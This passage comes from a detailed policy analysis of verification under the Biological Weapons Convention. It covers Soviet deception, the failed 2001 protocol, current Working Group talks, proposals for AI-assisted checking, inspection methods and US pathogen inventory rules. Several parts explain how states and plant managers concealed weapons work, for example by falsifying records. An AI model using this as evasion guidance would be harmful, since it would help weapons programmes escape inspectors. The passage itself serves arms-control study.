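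Evidence on the quality of CBM submissions is mostly opinion. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts, and report long-standing doubts about whether submissions are complete and accurate. They conclude that CBMs have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. Interviews can show that experts distrust the submissions, but finding out how often the submissions are wrong would require comparing them with what is in the laboratories.

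### The Soviet reports

Such a comparison became possible for the Soviet Union, which signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the treaty's three official custodians. At about the same time, it began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each and was built next to a civilian factory that made pesticides and other microbial products. Ken Alibek, who ran the plant in the 1980s, later put its wartime capacity at about 300 tonnes of anthrax.

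In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but other governments were suspicious. The dispute was one reason members wanted the CBMs, especially a form for reporting unusual outbreaks.

The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987. Its reports named real laboratories, including some that belonged to the defence ministry, and described their work as protective or medical. A foreign government with a satellite could have confirmed many of the addresses. But the 1987 forms were for research centres and had no section for production plants, so they did not cover the plant at Stepnogorsk, the most incriminating site in the programme.

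Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989. The reports had not revealed it. The British and American governments raised it privately with Moscow, which led to visits to some of the sites from 1991. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia stated on the new form F that offensive work had continued until March 1992. It denied ever having had a stockpile. The United States has never accepted that account as complete, and since 2021 the State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Other members can't settle the dispute by reading Russia's CBMs.

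In August 2025 Russia's delegate told the other members that the country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987. If so, for about five of those years it was filing reports while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. A state with a weapons programme has a good reason to report punctually, so regular participation doesn't show that a state has no such programme.

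The Soviet case exposes a legal weakness that would also matter with a smaller violator, though one could object that it is too easy a test, since no declaration would stop a superpower that had decided to cheat. CBMs are only "politically binding", and members still disagree about whether that means they must report or merely should. The Soviet programme violated the treaty's ban on weapons, but the false reports about it added little to the charge because there was no legal duty to file true ones. If declarations were mandatory, leaving out a site would itself be a violation, and other states could prove it without showing what the site was for.

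### The draft protocol

Members tried to create such a duty in the 1990s. A group of government experts known as VEREX listed 21 possible verification measures, and a special conference met in 1994 to consider them. According to the United Nations record, one delegation argued there that VEREX had shown verification was possible at reasonable cost. The conference set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which began work in January 1995. In March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a complete compromise text of about 200 pages.

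The negotiators first had to decide which sites would declare. A rule that covered every laboratory able to grow bacteria would have swept in universities, hospitals, breweries and dairies by the thousand. A rule that covered only maximum-containment laboratories would have missed Al Hakam, where Iraq grew anthrax with very little containment. Tóth's text therefore used several "triggers", any one of which would oblige a state to declare a facility:

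- work in a biological defence programme
- maximum containment, or high containment combined with certain other activities
- certain kinds of work with agents on an agreed list, such as producing them in quantity or modifying them genetically
- production of vaccines, for people or animals, and some other large-scale microbial production

Combining criteria was meant to limit the number of facilities that had to declare. A brewery has large fermenters but no dangerous pathogens, and a hospital laboratory may identify anthrax in a patient's blood without growing much of it. The drafters did not want declarations from either. The list of agents was used only to decide who had to declare and did not narrow the treaty's ban, which still depended on purpose. Russia had pressed for definitions and threshold quantities, but others feared that these would create loopholes.

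Inspectors from a new organisation would then have visited declared sites chosen at random. They would have given about two weeks' notice and stayed for up to two days, and the host would have decided how much they saw. To illustrate with invented figures, if the triggers had captured 2,000 sites and inspectors had made 100 visits a year, each site would have had a 5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years. A state planning a long programme at a declared site would therefore have had to prepare a cover story that could withstand a visit.

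If a declaration looked wrong or a site seemed to be missing, other members could have asked for clarification, which might have led to a further visit. For serious suspicions, the text provided for investigations at a facility, or in the field after an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak. A facility investigation would have needed the approval of a majority of the organisation's executive council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A state with enough allies on the council could therefore have blocked a facility investigation much more easily than a chemical weapons inspection.

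### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. The first US objection was that the protocol would fail to detect violations. A government with a weapons programme would put it in an undeclared building, or run it in a declared one and remove the evidence in the two weeks before a visit. If inspectors then found nothing, their visit would make the government appear to be complying.

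The second objection was that the measures would harm those who complied with the treaty. The United States has more biodefence laboratories and biotechnology companies than any other country, so it would have received many of the visits. Declarations about biodefence could show an enemy which agents the country had no defence against. Companies feared that visits would expose their production strains, the microbes they had bred or engineered to make drugs. A chemical company can let an inspector take a sample of its product without revealing how to make it, but a few cells of a production strain may be all a competitor needs. The United States also worried that the text would weaken the export controls it coordinated with its allies outside the treaty.

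Defenders of the protocol answered that nobody had expected visits alone to find weapons. Some, including Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, argued that the measures would work in combination. A state would have to make a declaration, others could compare it with their own intelligence, and any discrepancy would give them something specific to ask about. Defenders also responded to concerns about secrets, pointing out that the host controlled access during visits and that American chemical companies were already subject to inspections. Some added that US negotiators had spent years weakening the visits and investigations that they now criticized as weak.

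Iraq's case provides some evidence for the American position. Iraq fooled UN inspectors at the foot-and-mouth vaccine plant even though they had far greater powers, so a two-day visit on the host's terms would probably not have done better. But Al Hakam did make inspectors suspicious on their first visit, which led them to ask questions that Iraq could not answer. The protocol would have given other states a right to ask such questions, but not UNSCOM's power to insist on a reply.

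Within weeks, on 4 September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, and planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials said all of this work was defensive, but the US had declared none of it in its CBMs. The Nevada plant supports Mahley's first objection, since its builders wanted to see whether such a facility could escape notice, and it did. But the secrecy also strengthens the case for the protocol, because any foreign government that had discovered the projects would have had reason to suspect a weapons programme.

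The American case against the visits was therefore strong, but it was weaker as a case for having no protocol at all. Without the protocol, members went on relying on CBMs, which also can't detect cheating and come with no right to clarification. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, other members refused, and the review conference adjourned for a year without a result. The mandate has never been formally ended, and diplomats still add a sentence to new documents saying that the text does not affect it.

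### The Working Group since 2022

Members returned to verification in earnest only in December 2022, when a review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. The group has 15 days of meetings a year until the end of 2026 to cover seven topics, including confidence-building measures and verification. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman circulated that October, is the most detailed public version of the group's plans. It proposes more training on CBMs and would let struggling states submit partial reports for the time being. Members would review the forms every five years. The support unit would compile "factual information" from the reports so that members could see trends, and would be the first to have the job of reading them all.

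The draft would create another working group on verification to consider on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate allegations, a possible new organisation, and mandatory declarations "harmonized with existing and possible future CBMs". In August 2025, Switzerland had asked members to consider whether it would be useful to turn some CBMs into declarations for a verification regime. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Even if members adopt the whole package, they would spend about five years discussing whether to require declarations, which the 2001 text would have made mandatory.

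Progress towards adopting it was slow at first but sped up in 2026. The December 2025 session ended with about half the text agreed. The annual meeting of members that followed was scheduled for three days but closed on the first without agreement on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In February 2026 the agreed share, counting text settled informally, rose from about 60% to 75%. It had reached 93.5% by the end of the ninth session, held from 17 to 21 August 2026, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting report for CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

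Delegates finished the section on confidence-building measures on the last afternoon of that session. Peru had tried to balance proposals to change the forms with proposals for voluntary measures, such as inviting foreign experts to visit a laboratory. At lunchtime the United States and Iran both asked for more time. In the verification section, the Netherlands offered a compromise using wording from Article I, which settled almost all the remaining points on what the new group should discuss.

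These percentages overstate how close members are. All agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional, and no state has to honour it if the whole report fails. The chairman had also set aside the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and whether the annual meeting may take decisions between review conferences. States divide on several others:

| Subject | Positions |
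|---|---|
| Legal force | Some states say that verification must be legally binding to work. Others would mix binding and voluntary measures. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". |
| Scope | The United States wants to verify only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others want to include more, and some want to cover Article X, on sharing technology for peaceful uses. |
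| Laboratories abroad | Russia wants a new form for military biological work that a state carries out in other countries. |
| Sources | Iran does not want the support unit to use open sources when it compiles information on CBMs. |
| Exports | The United States wants the text to call national export controls important. Belarus objected, and China wanted export rules tied to Article X. |

CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the dispute over scope as long-standing. The dispute concerns substance as well as drafting. If verification covers Article X, a country that refuses to sell a fermenter could be accused of non-compliance alongside one that misuses it. The exchange over exports in a United Nations (2026) transcript of 20 August is part of the same dispute. It bears directly on declarations because suppliers' records disproved Iraq's account, and a verification system without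 access to such records would lack the best evidence UNSCOM had.

Guthrie writes that a large majority of delegations broadly support the draft and that Iran and Russia have raised the objections in recent sessions. But his daily reports from August, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), show that the United States was the only country holding out on several points, including who may donate to a fund for technical assistance. The tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting follows on 14 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that the process risked "imploding" if they failed.

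### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol, and it included almost no detail.

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that such a system could plausibly translate CBMs, compare them across years and flag omissions. The software could also search procurement notices, patents, trade data and scientific papers for changes that call for an explanation, such as a laboratory suddenly ceasing to publish. Human analysts would review the flags, and members could then raise questions through the consultations the treaty already allows. The article proposes a voluntary one-year pilot using only information from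 outside the sites.

Automated analysis would be useful because 59% of the officials polled never or hardly ever read another country's report. Software that read all 113 reports would at least find the contradictions. Trade data look the most promising for this, since software can search far more invoices than UNSCOM's inspectors could. But no treaty body exists to receive such records, and no member has to provide them.

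The data also favour secretive countries. A system trained on public CBMs would have access to about a third of the reports, and most of its information would be about the open, wealthy countries that publish a great deal. If Iran's objection to open sources prevailed, the support unit could not even compare a report with a newspaper. Software that compared the Soviet reports of the late 1980s with each other would probably have found them consistent, because the same officials wrote them to support the same story.

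Since then the American plans have become more modest, at least in public. On 19 August 2026 the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event in Geneva on using AI to help carry out the convention. The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, did not mention verification. It listed a discussion of "near-term, practical applications", and of longer-term opportunities once models are more mature and more of the necessary data is available.

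## Inspecting laboratories and plants with both peaceful and military uses

A state can list a laboratory in its CBMs without anyone going there to check. In the early 1990s, American, British and Russian officials visited some of each other's biological sites, and a few other governments held practice inspections at vaccine and drug plants. Apart from the inspections in Iraq, these visits and practice inspections are the main evidence of what an inspector can establish at a site that may have a lawful reason to grow dangerous microbes.

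### The first visits, 1991

After Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, President Gorbachev invited a joint American and British team to see four Biopreparat institutes, and the team went in January 1991. The fullest public account is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits. The teams' reports were still classified when he wrote it, so outsiders depend heavily on what participants chose to tell.

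The two sides first had to agree on how long the visits would last, what counted as the site and how the visitors could record what they saw. While these talks dragged on, Soviet officials cleaned up and prepared cover stories. At Obolensk, they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the main aerosol chambers, claiming that quarantine rules required it. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts described test chambers as agricultural equipment and enclosed milling machines as salt grinders.

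An aerosol chamber is a sealed vessel in which researchers spray microbes into the air. Owning one is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a defence laboratory may use it to test whether a vaccine protects animals that breathe in anthrax. But some Soviet chambers could also disperse microbes with explosives, as a bomb would, and a civilian drug institute has no obvious need for that.

In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it saw fermenters and derelict weapons-filling lines from the programme the United States had ended in 1969. The Soviet side said the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly considers this claim an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, but a visitor can't tell from derelict equipment whether its owner means to repair it.

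### The Trilateral Statement and what the visitors found

In September 1992 the three governments set more formal terms for the visits in a joint statement. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unlimited access, sampling and talks with staff (Los Angeles Times, 1992). One aim was to determine whether any site had equipment or capacity inconsistent with its stated purpose.

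Western teams then visited four Russian sites, two on each trip. According to a written answer in the UK Parliament, the trips ran from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994. The minister refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly later identified them as a veterinary virology institute at Pokrov, chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, and Obolensk, which was visited for a second time. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, lists Berdsk and Omutninsk among Biopreparat's production and mobilisation plants. A mobilisation plant is one that a state keeps ready to switch to weapons in wartime.

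At the first three sites, the visitors found large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and more containment than the current work required. A veterinary institute might well have high containment because foot-and-mouth virus spreads easily, and Soviet planners had military reasons to harden all kinds of factories. The space for filling lines is harder to explain. The visitors' best evidence was the mismatch between the buildings and the work the hosts said they did there.

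The visitors could not follow this evidence into neighbouring facilities. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, but the Russian side defined a site by its legal owner instead of its perimeter fence. It offered access to these organisations only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list.

Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of these places and provided evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but produced no "smoking gun". The visits revealed much less about whether Russia was still violating the treaty. The visitors could recognise a cover story mainly because defectors had already told them what the rooms were for. Ken Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, confirmed after defecting that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

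### Return visits and collapse

Russia insisted on visits in return. In February and March 1994 its officials went to three American sites and one British one, spending three or four days at each. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer. At Vigo, Indiana, where the United States had built a plant to grow anthrax during the Second World War, the visitors found equipment from the 1940s in a dilapidated building. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. A Russian defence official quoted by TASS, the state news agency, also recalls the industry's reaction as extremely negative. Kelly thinks the visits probably did not harm Pfizer commercially, but says the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001.

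The British visit went better. Russia suspected Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool, of making anthrax. Evans had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War. With government advisers present, the company gave the Russians the access they asked for and, in Kelly's judgement, showed that it had never done prohibited work.

The process stalled over military sites, where the Western governments believed the core of the Soviet programme had been. Russia would agree only to rules that limited a visit to two days, defined the site narrowly and required both sides to approve the visit's objectives. It also wanted access to American and British facilities in other countries. In London in April 1994 the Western side gave a confidential account of its own past weapons programmes, and Russia did not reciprocate. Its presentation in Moscow that autumn fell far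 short of what the others expected. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered. Kelly blames Russian secrecy for much of the failure, but also says the American and British governments had other business with Russia that they thought more likely to succeed.

### Trial inspections

A trial inspection is a practice inspection at a site whose owner has volunteered. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention relied heavily on trials. Mathews, in *Approaching an "End-Game" in the Negotiation of the BWC Protocol*, counts about 70 at chemical plants, followed by a meeting to compare lessons. For biology, Mathews could find only a small number by March 2000. Governments had reported them piecemeal and had never met to analyse them.

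| Host or inspecting state | Site | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Canada | Large vaccine facility | 1993 |
| United Kingdom | Pilot plant of a drug company | 1993 |
| Switzerland | Vaccine production plant, chosen as if at random | June 1999 |

The first two appear in the report of VEREX (1993), the expert group that met before the protocol talks. The report describes them in one paragraph, which omits team sizes and visit lengths. It includes the governments' own account that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Switzerland's *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* (1999) is a seven-page working paper submitted to the protocol negotiators.

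The usual protection for secrets was managed access, which Britain had developed in practice inspections at its own military sites, including a nuclear weapons store. The host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host might cover a control panel or black out a recipe, but must then find another way to answer the inspectors' question. Mathews reports that company staff who had taken part in biological practice visits did not expect occasional visits to be a problem, because drug regulators already inspected them more often and more closely. But these were volunteers, while Pfizer had been a reluctant host. Kelly writes that managed access failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation, and that a host who abuses it can create further suspicion.

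The trials therefore provide some evidence that an honest company can tolerate inspections, but almost none about whether inspectors would catch a dishonest one. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, convened 35 experts and warned in *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* that adopting untested techniques could weaken the ban.

In CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), 14 veterans of the American drug and biotechnology industries offered the most detailed plan for closing this gap. Inspectors would spend five days at a volunteer company's plant. They would tour it, examine its collection of microbial strains, take a sample of the final product, review documents, interview staff and then cross-check what they had learned. The company could black out confidential data that had no bearing on the treaty. *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* also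 complained that the US government had not carried out the study of inspections that a 1999 law required.

More recent visits have had a less adversarial purpose. In 2015 experts from three countries visited five facilities and commented on one another's CBMs. In August 2016 Germany invited government and independent experts to a military biodefence institute in Munich for three days, according to UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024). A host that invites its own inspectors probably has little to hide, so these visits can build trust but are a weak test of whether inspectors could detect a violation.

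### What VEREX concluded

VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Twelve were off-site, including declarations, satellite images and surveys of scientific publications. The other nine were on-site and included interviews, audits, sampling, medical examination of staff and permanent monitoring by instruments. For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could separate prohibited from permitted work, whether it could settle doubts, how much money and equipment it would require, and what secrets it would expose.

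The VEREX experts agreed that no single measure could reliably separate prohibited from permitted work. They then examined five combinations, looking for cases in which measures together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects. One combination joined declarations, information shared between governments, satellite images and a visual inspection. The satellite images might show a building missing from the declaration, and the inspectors could then ask to see inside it. The experts found that some combinations would improve the information in this way, but that others would keep or even compound the weaknesses of the individual measures. Declarations were the measure they most often wanted to combine with others.

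VEREX worked by consensus, and this finding was cautious. The group did not estimate how often any combination of measures would catch a violator, and its mandate did not include recommending a system. Zakaria and Naik, writing for the International Science Council, now consider many of the 21 measures redundant. Their *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes newer tools, including portable gene sequencers and tamper-proof records. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Paxton and Yassif, 2025) compiles another set of options and also covers the procedures and institutions needed to handle the data.

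### Documents and interviews

In a document audit, inspectors compare records that different people made for different reasons, such as purchase orders, batch records, maintenance logs and waste receipts. Audits are best at establishing the scale of a plant's activity. They can also help inspectors judge its purpose, since a plant that claims to make vaccine should have customers, quality tests and a plausible budget. The CSIS group called the document review virtually the lifeblood of an inspection. But honest plants also have gaps in their records, because batches fail, clerks make mistakes and standards of record-keeping vary. Audits have the best track record of any method here. Drug regulators use them routinely, and UN inspectors used them to show that Iraq's account of its growth medium was false.

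Inspectors use interviews to find out what staff know and whether their accounts agree. Interviews are the most direct way to ask about purpose, and the smallpox admission at Koltsovo shows that they can also reveal the presence of an organism. But a nervous technician may contradict himself much as a liar would, and someone at a vaccine company may refuse to answer to protect a trade secret. Managers can also coach their staff. In Russia and Iraq, interviews worked best when inspectors already had documents or a defector's account to compare with the answers.

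### Sampling and genetic analysis

Inspectors can swab drains, air filters and fermenter valves, or take liquid from a tank. They seal the samples and record everyone who handles them, to guard against later claims that the samples were switched. A laboratory then looks for DNA from particular organisms using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one fragment into about a billion (2³⁰). Sequencing, which reads the order of the DNA's letters, can then identify the strain and may show that someone has modified it.

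PCR detects traces, so it can show that an organism was present but not how much of it the plant grew. It also cannot establish purpose, because a vaccine plant may use the organism every day, a defence laboratory may need it to test detectors, and anthrax spores occur naturally in soil where infected livestock have died. A negative result is weak evidence if the host had time to disinfect. VEREX had even less confidence in samples taken outside the site, which it expected to be of poor quality, with a possibly high risk of both false positives and false negatives.

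UN inspectors took samples in Iraq, but the two sides argued about sampling during the trilateral visits. The CSIS group considered sampling the strongest tool, apart from documents, for finding conclusive evidence of a violation. Yet in routine inspections of manufacturing plants, the group would let inspectors automatically sample only the final product. This protects the production strain, but would probably miss a hidden weapons line, since a company is very unlikely to put the agent in its vaccine. Zakaria and Naik's hand-held sequencers would give inspectors quicker results on site, but would still show only whether an agent is present.

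### Satellites and public sources

Satellite images can show where a building is, how large it is and when it changed. VEREX rated the chance of detecting a violation this way as low, because microbiology has no distinctive appearance from outside. A vaccine company expanding after an epidemic may add the same kind of windowless hall and bigger cooling plant as a secret weapons programme. Scientific papers, patents and trade data can reveal more about the kind of work and sometimes its scale. They can also make innocent sites look suspicious, since a team may stop publishing because it has applied for a patent or its defence research is classified.

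These sources are more useful for choosing where to go and what to ask. Satellite images helped the Western teams plan their visits to Russia. Zakaria and Naik propose using AI to scan images for changes to a facility and to search trade and financial data for unusual patterns.

### Software and tamper-evident records

Many laboratories now keep their records in a laboratory information management system, a database that timestamps each entry. Entries may cover samples taken from the freezer, chemicals used, people entering a room and the state of the equipment. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how machine learning could monitor these entries. The software would learn what is normal for the site and flag departures, such as unusually frequent withdrawals of one strain. A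 person would then decide whether the flagged entry needs explaining.

The software measures changes in activity, so it helps assess the scale of work at a site but only indirectly its purpose. It would flag a vaccine laboratory responding to an outbreak, but might miss a weapons project that was already under way when its baseline was set, because the project's activity would be treated as normal. Drug manufacturers already use similar tools to detect production faults. Smith and colleagues found that laboratories' use of these tools for oversight is not systematically documented, and that nobody has used them for BWC reporting.

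Tamper-evident records help inspectors detect documents forged after the event. The laboratory runs each record through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters that changes if even one digit of the record changes. The laboratory sends the string and the time to a ledger that several organisations hold, but keeps the record private. An inspector who later sees the record can compute the string again and compare it with the one in the ledger.

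If the strings match, the record has not changed since that date. This check would have made it hard for Iraq to pass off its "recreated" delivery papers as originals. But a match does not show what was present, on what scale or for what purpose, and a clerk who enters a false figure on the day still gets a valid string for it. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a laboratory correcting a typing error or changing software. The US Food and Drug Administration has run a pilot in which six industry platforms used such ledgers to trace medicines. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed their ledger for cargo documents because too few companies joined. Using such ledgers in weapons inspections is still a proposal.

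### A plant that lawfully grows anthrax

A hypothetical plant makes anthrax vaccine in a 500-litre fermenter. It grows a weakened strain of the bacterium, filters out the cells, and makes the vaccine from a protein left in the liquid. Inspectors would therefore expect to find anthrax DNA in the fermenter even if the plant made only vaccine.

Sequencing gives inspectors a little more information. Weakened vaccine strains usually lack the genes for the capsule, a coat that protects the bacterium from the immune system. If inspectors find capsule genes in the production fermenter, the plant's operators need to explain them. There may be a legitimate explanation, because vaccine makers can lawfully keep a virulent strain in a separate laboratory to test whether vaccinated animals survive, and a trace could have come from there.

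The records are more informative because a vaccine maker discards the bacteria, while a weapon maker wants to keep them. For example, the plant might declare 20 batches a year, each using 12 kg of growth medium.

| Yearly record | 20 batches, as declared | 25 batches, five of which failed | 25 batches, five of them secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium bought | 240 kg | 300 kg | 300 kg |
| Fermenter runs | 20 | 25 | 25 |
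| Batches in the quality-control files | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Loads of bacteria sterilised as waste | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Inspectors could not tell the last two cases apart from the supplier's invoices alone, since both show an extra 60 kg of medium. An accurate waste log would distinguish them, but a careful manager would invent five failed batches and add five false entries to the log. The inspectors might still catch this by asking the waste contractor how much it collected, or by asking the technicians who supposedly tested the failed batches what went wrong.

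Even if the manager had no answer, the inspectors would have established only that the plant made five undeclared batches, which might have been an unlicensed veterinary vaccine. They could report that the declaration was false and the extra production unexplained, and other governments would have to decide what to infer.

### Can inspectors judge purpose?

Sceptics think that complete records would not solve the problem. Donald Mahley, rejecting the protocol in 2001, argued that the traditional approach to verification had worked for other weapons but was not workable for biological ones. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote this argument to oppose it. Zakaria and Naik also favour verification, but concede that nobody could verify all biological research, because so much of it has both peaceful and military uses.

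A defence laboratory is harder to verify than the vaccine plant. Its staff may grow a virulent strain, turn it into an aerosol and measure how well it gets past a mask. An attacker would want the same results. Inspectors will find the records consistent whether the government only wants better masks or also wants to keep open the option of a weapon later, because in both cases the staff have so far done only the declared work.

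Britain argued in a 1995 working paper that most weapons programmes have to do things that do not fit their cover. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) quotes the paper at length. Britain dismissed "bean counting" of equipment and microbes, and wanted inspectors to judge whether the information about a site was consistent and plausible. Over several years, inspectors would learn what a country's normal biological work looked like, so that an odd purchase or an oversized building would stand out.

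Inspectors can reduce false alarms by checking several independent records instead of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of 2,000 declared sites are making weapons, and that checking one record raises an alarm at 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. Inspectors would get about 100 false alarms and two real ones. If they pursued only the sites where two independent records raised an alarm, they could expect about five false alarms. With three records they could expect fewer than one, but their chance of catching a given guilty site would fall from 90% to 73%.

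This works only if the records are independent. In a state-run programme, the same official could easily write all three. A false story would then pass every check, and an honest misunderstanding might fail them all. Invoices from foreign suppliers and accounts from defectors were so valuable in Iraq and Russia because they did not come from the host state.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) aims to make judging a facility's purpose more systematic. It would classify facilities by four indicators: technical risk, such as unjustified possession of dangerous agents; oversight by senior staff; negligence; and transparency. Technical risk is close to the treaty's own test, but the other three seem at least as likely to measure good management as peaceful purpose. A disciplined weapons institute could score well for its training, vetting and safety plans, while a careless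 university laboratory would score badly. Pfizer's resistance to the Russian visit would have counted against it on transparency.

More theory is unlikely to settle how well inspectors can do this. Revill suggests that interested countries hold new trial inspections and that BWC members set up a second VEREX. To measure detection, a host would have to hide something, such as five extra batches, from inspectors who did not know whether there was anything to find. Members would also have to decide how much to pay. The BWC's budget in 2023 was $2.1 million, including a support unit of four people. In 2022, the OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections alone, and the IAEA allocated more than $166 million to nuclear verification.

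## Pathogen inventories and export licences for biology

Nobody inspects laboratories for the BWC, so most routine checking happens under national law. Many governments require laboratories to list the dangerous microbes they keep, and require exporters to get a licence before sending such microbes, or the equipment to grow them, to certain countries. The American rules are among the most detailed, and their failures are unusually well documented.

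### What a laboratory has to list

The United States applies its strictest rules to "select agents", the microbes and toxins that it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Examples are anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and African swine fever virus. An organisation that wants to hold, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the public health agency CDC and the agriculture department's inspection service APHIS run jointly. In 2024, the programme had 230 registered organisations, a little over a third of them academic. It also vets individuals, and that year it had 8,902 active security assessments and denied access to 18 people.

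The required records depend on what the material is and whether anyone is using it. This table combines the regulation, Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.17 Records*, with the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022):

| Inventory entry | Microbe in long-term storage | Microbe in current use | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and strain or type | Yes | No | Yes |
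| Quantity acquired, date and source | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantity now held | Number of containers | No | Amount in each vial, after every use |
| Where it is and who moved it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purpose of use | Yes | No | Yes |

"Working stock" is material that is part of an ongoing experiment, used often or kept only briefly. As a rule of thumb, a vial that nobody has touched for 30 days counts as long-term storage. Working stock must stay in registered rooms with vetted staff, but it needs no inventory entry. Infected animals do need one, even when the flasks of bacteria used to infect them are exempt as working stock. The Federal Select Agent Program's advice is not entirely consistent, because its *Security Plan Guidance*, an older document, includes working stock in the inventory.

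Toxins get stricter treatment because they do not reproduce. A laboratory that held 100 mg of a toxin, used 12 mg and destroyed 8 mg should have 80 mg left, and an inspector can check the vials against that figure. Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation on a much larger scale, and it works for them because nuclear material does not reproduce either.

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Inspectors compare the inventory list with the contents of the freezers. They may ask for sealed archive boxes to be opened and count the vials inside. They can also ask for laboratory notebooks, approved research protocols and the log of who entered which room, which gives them some way to check the stated purpose of use. Between inspections, a laboratory must audit a scientist's whole collection when the collection moves, when the scientist arrives or leaves, or after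 a theft or loss. The programme lets laboratories choose how thorough these audits are, and they may count sealed containers instead of the vials inside.

In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors. This is reassuring about the theft of whole vials, but a thief who took a little material and returned the vial would not have caused a loss report.

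### 9,200 extra vials

In January 2009, staff at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, did a spot check and found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that was supposed to hold 16. The army had tightened its checks the month before because the FBI had concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself before he could be charged, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

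The four extra samples led to an argument about how to check an inventory. The laboratory had been looking for every item in its database. The army wanted staff to start from the freezers and match everything in them to the database, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. Looking for listed items tests only whether an inventory is correct, so checking that it is complete requires starting from the freezers.

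The commander suspended research on select agents in February and told staff in a memo that there were probably more unlisted vials. Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* quotes the memo's explanation: accounting errors, transcription errors and material that nobody had reassigned when its owner left. Staff then searched 335 freezers and refrigerators, finishing in late May.

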